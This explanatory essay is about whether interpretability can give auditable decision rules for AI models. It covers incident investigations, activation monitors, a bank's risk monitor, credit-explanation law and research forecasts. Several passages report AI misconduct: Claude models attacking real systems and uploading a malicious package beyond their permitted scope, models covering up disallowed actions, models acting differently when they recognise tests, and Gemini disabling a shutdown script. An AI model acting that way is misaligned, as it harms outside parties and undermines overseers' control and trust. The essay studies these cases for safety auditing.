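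Investigators did best with black-box tools, which need no access to the target model's internals. Interpretability tools helped with targets that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, but these were the easiest to audit, and most other tools worked on them too. This suggests that internal access helps least with the targets that are hardest to audit. The result may partly reflect how well an AI investigator uses each tool, and a human expert might learn more from the internals.

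Identifying a hidden behaviour is also a much smaller task than writing out a decision tree. An investigator who discovers that a model flatters its users has found one consideration that affects the model's answers, but not how much weight it has or where it belongs in the tree's sequence of tests.

An audit that catches planted behaviour can still miss behaviour that nobody planted. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a test showing that the company's pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. Those audits later did not reveal how recklessly Claude Mythos 5 would behave in a security exercise.

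### What internal analysis added to the incident investigations

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database.

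The model's chain of thought repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted this and reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company listed the models' awareness of the real internet among the questions it hadn't fully answered. In September it withdrew the July claim, writing that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from Claude's statements.

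The investigators used two tools to read the models' activations. The first, a natural language autoencoder, has one part that turns an activation into a paragraph of text and another that rebuilds the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry information about the activation, but individual sentences can still be false. The second, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

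Mythos 5 explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's text indicated that something was real, but the surrounding reasoning did not. The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, and only "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That caution seems right, because Anthropic gives no comparable figure for exercises that really were simulated, so readers can't tell how often the autoencoder produces such text by mistake.

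The autoencoder's text also described 4% of the model's reassuring answers to follow-up questions as rationalisation, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this could be harmless, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and the tool may have been describing that answer.

The evidence about the second model, which is an unreleased research model, is equally thin. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 responses, but it carried on with the task anyway in 210 of those 225. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable sign in responses where the model stopped. If that comparison used only the other 15 responses, a sign that appears in 5% of responses would be missing from all 15 about half the time.

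### Rerunning the incidents with altered evidence

The investigators learned more by editing the evidence the models saw and restarting them from the middle of an incident. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The model wrote in its chain of thought that the company's website was real.

| Change to the record | Runs in which the model acted against the real site |
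|---|---|
| None | 68.7% |
| A domain record showing that the business was years old | 66.7% |
| A banner stating that access was not permitted | 22.9% |
| A forceful note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

These figures come close to decision weights. The banner lowered the rate by 46 percentage points, and most of the remaining actions only read data. Further evidence that the target was real had almost no effect. An auditor can conclude that apparent permission affected the model's behaviour much more than whether the company was real.

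Mythos 5 responded differently. Just before it committed to uploading the package, the investigators added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted against the targets in about 45% of runs, so the belief it had stated probably didn't drive the attack. One unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do so. The model's behavior looks more like a test with a very high threshold than a weight that grows with the evidence.

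Timing also mattered. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in the record, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A table with one weight for "instruction to stay in scope" would not show this difference.

Rerunning the model from an edited transcript has limits, since the model may partly be continuing harmful behaviour from earlier in the transcript. Anthropic says it is less certain about these reruns and the internal tools than about the chain of thought and follow-up answers, which researchers have the most experience interpreting. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the July mistake or with results from one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the prompts, the actions and their results.

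### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Ruling out problems that nobody has seen is harder than investigating a known incident, where the investigator can work backwards from what happened. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely in its models. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment.

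METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July, though they described this as a best guess. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

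The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions.

The most ambitious version of the claim is that interpretability can produce a readable account of everything a model does. Such an account would let a developer look for a hidden goal directly. Without one, Anthropic has to argue from past experience and tests. The argument METR found most convincing, that the model's capabilities are limited, will weaken as models improve.

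### A monitor from a bank

Banks have their own reasons to look inside models, because an AI agent can place a trade or send a client instruction that nobody can reverse. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) describe a monitor that reads an agent's activations just before the agent acts. The two Barclays analysts also discussed their method in October on a Risk.net podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026).

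The monitor works in three steps:

1. It records the agent's activations in several layers and averages them over the last 32 tokens.
2. Sparse autoencoders turn the averages into features.
3. One weighted sum of selected features gives the probability that the agent needs a tool, such as a data lookup. Another estimates whether the next action carries low, medium or high risk.

The third step is a scorecard that uses features as its considerations. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, the first scorecard correctly classified 75.3% of steps by whether they needed a tool. It missed 267 of the 1,027 steps that needed one and wrongly flagged 225 of the 966 that didn't. In a separate replay, it flagged about three-quarters of the cases where the agent had failed to make a necessary tool call.

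The risk scorecard classified 90.3% of the 987 test actions correctly. That is only slightly better than labeling every action low risk, which would have scored 88.8% because 876 of the actions were low risk. The scorecard was useful mainly because it identified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions.

An operator looking for reasons would learn little from either scorecard. The one for tool use has 200 features for GPT-OSS and 2,000 for Gemma 3 27B. Two of the strongest for GPT-OSS are labeled "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language", which describe a topic but don't explain why the agent needs a tool. Deleting the ten strongest features reversed the monitor's answer in four cases out of ten, but this shows only what the monitor depends on. Tatsat and Shater leave it to future work to determine whether the same features control the agent's actions.

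They also found that probes on raw activations predicted more accurately on the main test. They kept the features because a reviewer can at least inspect them after a failure. Their experiments used public data and open models, so the results don't show how the monitor would perform on a bank's own systems.

### What the law requires

The EU's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this means for credit in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*. An Austrian court had already found that the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had told a customer too little about how it assessed her. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form, according to the ruling as quoted in datenschutz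 notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

Just handing over an algorithm doesn't meet this standard, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, a summary from a society for technology lawyers. It may be appropriate instead to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the company must explain any difference between the result it disclosed and the one its profiling produced. The Court recognised that this right must be balanced against trade secrets.

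An explanation therefore has to be both faithful and readable, and the methods for converting or imitating networks tend to achieve only one. No customer could follow the exact tree with 7.6 million nodes, and a scorecard like J-Miner's isn't the procedure the classifier applied. A lender can meet both conditions by making the decision with a simple scorecard in the first place, as Rudin recommends.

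The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) adds a right for people seriously and adversely affected by a decision made with a high-risk AI system. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from whoever used the system, though these elements are much less than a complete rule. The right also applies when an official or loan officer decides based on the system's output. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

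The start date is less clear. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU then passed the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that, according to DLA Piper, moved the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. But A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that provisions the Omnibus didn't postpone still apply from 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the main high-risk obligations, so the postponement may not cover it. A cautious lender would treat the right as already in force.

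In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rulebook, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. Telling the applicant only that her score was too low isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, but its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) does not list refusal notices among the changes.

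One change does affect what a lender needs to know about its model. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender could be liable for a rule that harmed a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that the new Regulation B removes this doctrine after almost 50 years, but KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes that disparate-impact liability under other federal statutes and state laws is unchanged. Lenders may therefore still have to show how a rule treats whole groups, which the reasons for one refusal can't reveal.

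### One credit refusal

Suppose a lender uses the following rule and approves anyone whose total reaches 0.55. A woman applies for €12,000, scores 0.47, and is refused.

| Consideration | Applicant's score | Weight for loans over €10,000 | Weight for smaller loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Low debts | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Length of credit history | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 0.47 | 0.41 |

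To choose the main reason, the lender has to compare her with other people. Say that people who narrowly qualify for large loans average 0.6 for income, 0.6 for debts and 0.4 for history. She matches them on everything except debts, where she is 0.3 lower. Debts have a weight of 0.3, so this lowers her score by 0.09, and the lender gives debts as the main reason. But if the lender compares her with all applicants for large loans, and they average 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, her income lowers her score by 0.10, her debts by 0.06 and her history by 0.04. The main reason is then income, and either notice would be accurate.

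She may care more about what would have changed the result. Either a debt score of 0.57 or an income score of 0.76 would have been enough. The lender can find this out by rerunning the model, and the Court of Justice suggested providing this kind of information.

Suppose she pays off debts until her score reaches 0.57 and then, to be safe, asks for only €8,000. Her total is 0.12 + 0.17 + 0.20 = 0.49, and the lender refuses her again. The first explanation was correct, but it covered only the branch for large loans. She could have learned this beforehand from one more rerun, if she had known to ask for it.

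| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| What counted most against her? | A short list of reasons with a stated baseline |
| What would have changed the result? | Reruns with altered data |
| Would she get a smaller loan? | One more rerun |
| Does a higher income ever count against anyone? | A complete rule |
| Does the lender refuse anyone because of their address? | A complete rule |

The last two questions concern every possible applicant, but a sample can miss a rare rule, like the hiring model's rejection of anyone who had sued an employer. Even if changing the address on 3,000 randomly chosen applications altered no decision, address could still decide nearly one case in 1,000. If the table above is complete, an auditor can see that address isn't in it and that every weight on income is positive.

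## What researchers expect and why they disagree

The best-known forecasts about interpretability concern tools that detect problems in a model, or complete explanations of small models, rather than decision trees with explicit weights. Researchers disagree most about whether interpretability can achieve its most ambitious goal, a readable account of everything a large model does.

### The optimistic case

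Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company's goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, even in very advanced models.

Such a scan would cover the whole model, but in much less detail than a readable account, just as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how the brain works. By Amodei's own figures, a full account was still far away. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean the company had found at most about 3% of them. He expected there to be millions of circuits, of which people had traced only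 a small number by hand.

Anthropic looks unlikely to meet the 2027 goal. METR's reviewers lacked confidence in the company's detection methods in October 2026, and internal evidence resolved few questions in the incident investigations. The longer bet runs until 2030 to 2035 and is still undecided.

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who built the sparse transformers, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives an incomplete and sometimes misleading picture. A proper debugger quickly reveals wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know she was making. He also thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people understand why it works.

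Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become much smaller. In 2022, researchers studied how a model decides whether "Mary" or "John" receives the drink. They found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and didn't try to explain the modules that contain neurons. In sparse models, about six channels and neurons can explain behaviour of similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team trained new models to be readable instead of explaining existing ones. Drori's experiments showed that a small circuit can misrepresent the model it comes from.

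Gao proposes measuring progress with two kinds of test. In the first, researchers replace a model's activations with values predicted from written descriptions of its features and check whether the model still performs well. In the second, causal scrubbing, they replace activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent according to the explanation being tested. For example, if the explanation is that one step of a hiring model uses only whether the applicant has a licence, swapping one licensed applicant's activations at that step for another's should not make the model perform worse.

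In December 2025, Gao wrote that every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests. Tigges and colleagues have since had some success with a less strict form of the first test, in which they replaced only a neuron's strong activations. Replacing all the neurons at once would be much harder, because errors in one layer would affect the next. Gao next aims to produce a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, but he concedes that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible".

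### AI agents as interpreters

Many of the obstacles to interpretability arise because the work takes too much human labour, and AI agents could do that work instead. If a person needed one minute to describe each concept in a model, a billion concepts would take over 8,000 years of full-time work. If agents could do the same job for one cent per concept, it would cost $10 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. Cammarata's proposal to test explanations of neurons with experiments "at agentic scale" depends on this kind of labour.

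Agents already do some of this work. In a study of open models, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons based on the text that activates them, their automated descriptions and the words they promote. Steering a model's behaviour with the chosen neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. In another test, neurons helped show that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed only to hide it.

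The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic has used in incident investigations, automates the explanation of a model's activations. One part describes an activation in text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build both parts from copies of the model they want to explain.

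The researchers checked the explanations in three ways:

- They measured how informative the text was, and found that it improved during training for all three Claude models they tested. For instance, it could reveal a user's occupation when the conversation implied it.
- They compared individual findings with evidence from other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the text indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning this, and other methods supported the finding.
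- They gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These agents did better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

The third check is the most convincing, because the researchers knew the right answer. However, it doesn't show that each sentence in an explanation is true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. Suppose the text for a job application reads "the applicant is a nurse, and the employer prefers local people". If the first half is enough to rebuild most of the activation, the second half could be false without making the reconstruction much worse. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given explanation, and that the tool may hallucinate the reasoning it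 is supposed to reveal.

Checking becomes harder as agents produce more descriptions. If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen descriptions and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the descriptions are wrong. But if there are a billion descriptions, nearly ten million could still be wrong. She would also need another AI system to find the descriptions relevant to her question, and she would have to trust that system too.

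The labour argument is therefore strongest for the two more modest versions of the claim. Agents could fit and test thousands of rules for narrow classifiers, or trace a single decision and rerun it with changes. A person could check either result. For a whole model, agents might produce a complete account that no person could read.

### Whether a short description exists

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large models are complex systems, like the weather. He thinks researchers shouldn't expect to explain a model by tracing its neurons, just as meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracing every molecule. An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, but people want an explanation about a paragraph long, which is less than a kilobyte. Producing one would mean compressing the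 model by a factor of at least a billion. If that were possible, he argues, the model could probably have been much smaller to begin with.

This is a good argument against summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but a useful account could be much longer. A country's laws fill many volumes, but lawyers can still find the part they need. A model's file size is also a poor guide to the length of its shortest description. For example, a one-line program that generates a terabyte of random parameters is a complete description of the resulting file.

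The argument has even less force against the more modest versions. A rule for a narrow classifier has to describe only one kind of decision, and the trace of a single decision can leave out everything that didn't affect it. But Hendrycks gives a cautionary example for such traces. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that were involved in one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts no longer performed as well, so the explanation was incomplete.

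Hendrycks's objection is harder to answer. He argues that a short summary keeps the main patterns but loses the exceptions, where the risks often are. J-Miner's results fit this, since its scorecards reproduced the classifiers' correct decisions much more reliably than their mistakes.

Some specialists in model internals hold a similar view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. They think interpretability has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the heuristics.

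How much the tail matters depends on how quickly the exceptions become rare. Suppose a short rule matches 90% of a hiring model's decisions, and an auditor adds exceptions to it, starting with the most common. In one scenario, each exception is half as common as the one before. In the other, there are a million exceptions, and the second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on.

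| Decisions the rule still gets wrong | Exceptions needed if each is half as common as the last | Exceptions needed with a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | about 750 |
| 1% | 4 | about 237,000 |
| 0.1% | 7 | about 866,000 |

In the first scenario, the auditor gets a very accurate rule that fits on a page. In the second, she has to choose between a short rule and an accurate one. Optimists and sceptics could agree about the first 90% of decisions and still disagree about whether an auditable tree is possible.

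For language models, the evidence favours a long tail of concepts. Smith and colleagues report that larger sparse autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones left as unexplained error. J-Miner's sarcasm scorecard also improved only modestly with four times as many variables. But its spam scorecard matched nearly every decision with 16 variables, so some narrow tasks seem to have a short description.

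A long tail of facts is less of a problem for a decision tree than a long tail of heuristics. A hiring model may store facts about thousands of nursing colleges, but the tree needs only one test, "is the college accredited?", and a separate list of colleges that an auditor can sample. Heuristics that change how much experience counts in particular circumstances can't be moved to a list, because they are part of the decision rule.

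A reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that humans can't fully understand AI systems, because these systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, and that requires knowing the whole model. The same limit applies to the trace of a single decision, but an auditor can usually accept good evidence instead of certainty.

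Another reader asks whether every small region of the data could have a good explanation without any single explanation covering all of it. The exact tree for the forest-cover network comes close to this, with a simple formula at each of its more than 70,000 leaves. Similarly, every applicant could receive a correct trace of the decision about her even if nobody could write a readable rule that covered everyone.

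### Why two research teams changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Smith and colleagues were disappointed by the progress of that work, both their own and other people's. They list several obstacles:

- Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing.
- When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret.
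- Modern models use tools and hold long conversations, and their outputs involve random choices, so there is much more to explain than a single pass through the network.
- Models built to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most advanced systems.

The decision also reflected a new opportunity: recent models show behaviour that matters for safety, such as recognising tests, and researchers can now study it directly. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values results within two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives by then. It can't rule out that the more ambitious goals would work with enough time and investment, and still considers them one of several approaches worth trying.

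Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Jack Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had focused on fully understanding networks by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates more on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' activations and finding the causes of bad behaviour.

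One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so Anthropic needs to find out why. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect the alignment of future models.

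These reasons show that other work is urgent, but they don't show that full understanding is impossible, since a goal that is out of reach for the next 18 months may be achievable in 20 years. DeepMind's decision is stronger evidence of difficulty because it was partly a response to disappointing results. Together, the two changes make a readable account of a whole large model less likely in the near future, but they provide little evidence about readable rules for narrow classifiers.

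The changes may even help trace a single decision. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which factors in its situation drove the decision. An auditor would ask the same questions about a model's rejection of a job application.

The ambitious programme still attracts interest from companies. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This interest could bring more funding, but it isn't evidence that the research will succeed.

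### Whether partial understanding is enough

The DeepMind team's favourite example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic. In alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but it was also good at recognising tests. Lindsey's team recorded the model's activations for a prompt suggesting a test and a prompt suggesting a real user. They then changed the activations during the alignment tests:

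new activation = old activation − c × (activation for "test" − activation for "real user")

where c sets the strength of the change. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points out that this simple subtraction worked where years of research aimed at near-complete understanding had not helped. The difference between the two activations might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, which would have raised the rate artificially, but Smith and colleagues don't think this happened.

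Sometimes researchers can explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. DeepMind researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added an instruction that shutdown came first, it always complied. In effect, they had found the order of two tests in a decision tree, but only for this one situation.

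Partial understanding is much better suited to detecting a problem than to writing out a full explanation. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda's view was that seeing 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, if researchers combine it with other methods. Suppose each concept has a 90% chance of being one the tool can read, and the tool detects readable concepts 90% of the time. A monitor looking for one dangerous concept that appears twice would catch it with a probability of

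0.9 × (1 − 0.1²) ≈ 89%

A decision trace that depends on five independent considerations needs all of them, and the probability of that is only

(0.9 × 0.9)⁵ ≈ 35%

A company that wants an alarm could therefore be satisfied with a tool that would often give a rejected applicant an incomplete explanation.

Critics of the pragmatic approach doubt that interpretability tools will keep working even as an alarm. One reply to Gao argues that using the tools to correct models favors internal processes that are harder to detect. Deeper understanding might hold up better, because developers could fix the cause of a problem rather than suppress its visible signs. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that researchers who judge their work by practical results can end up neglecting understanding. Smith and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, but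 they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They expect researchers to do too much of it anyway, because it is the work many researchers enjoy most.

### Whether people's concepts are the right units

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Hendrycks replies that it is only an assumption that networks contain processes a person could grasp. He points out that people often can't explain their own choices, such as why they picked one parking space over the one beside it.

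This dispute affects all three versions of the claim, because every tree needs tests that people can name. It matters least for narrow classifiers, where a designer can choose readable considerations and check whether a rule based on them works. Results for traces of single decisions are mixed so far. Claude used a recognisable "Texas" step to find the capital, but it checked the colour of a banana without clearly going through the steps a person would expect.

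Hendrycks proposes instead studying patterns across many neurons, such as one that represents honesty, without first explaining each neuron. The subtraction that worked on Sonnet 4.5 uses this approach. Its success makes his claim that the returns from interpretability were "roughly nonexistent" look too pessimistic, but it supports his preference for starting with broad patterns. Anthropic's team has also added research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

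Broad patterns could give an auditor readable tests, but they may be too coarse for accurate weights. A pattern for "qualified applicant" might predict a hiring model's decisions well while combining the licence, the references and the written test into one number. A rejected applicant would learn that the model classed her as unqualified, but not which of the three she needed to improve.
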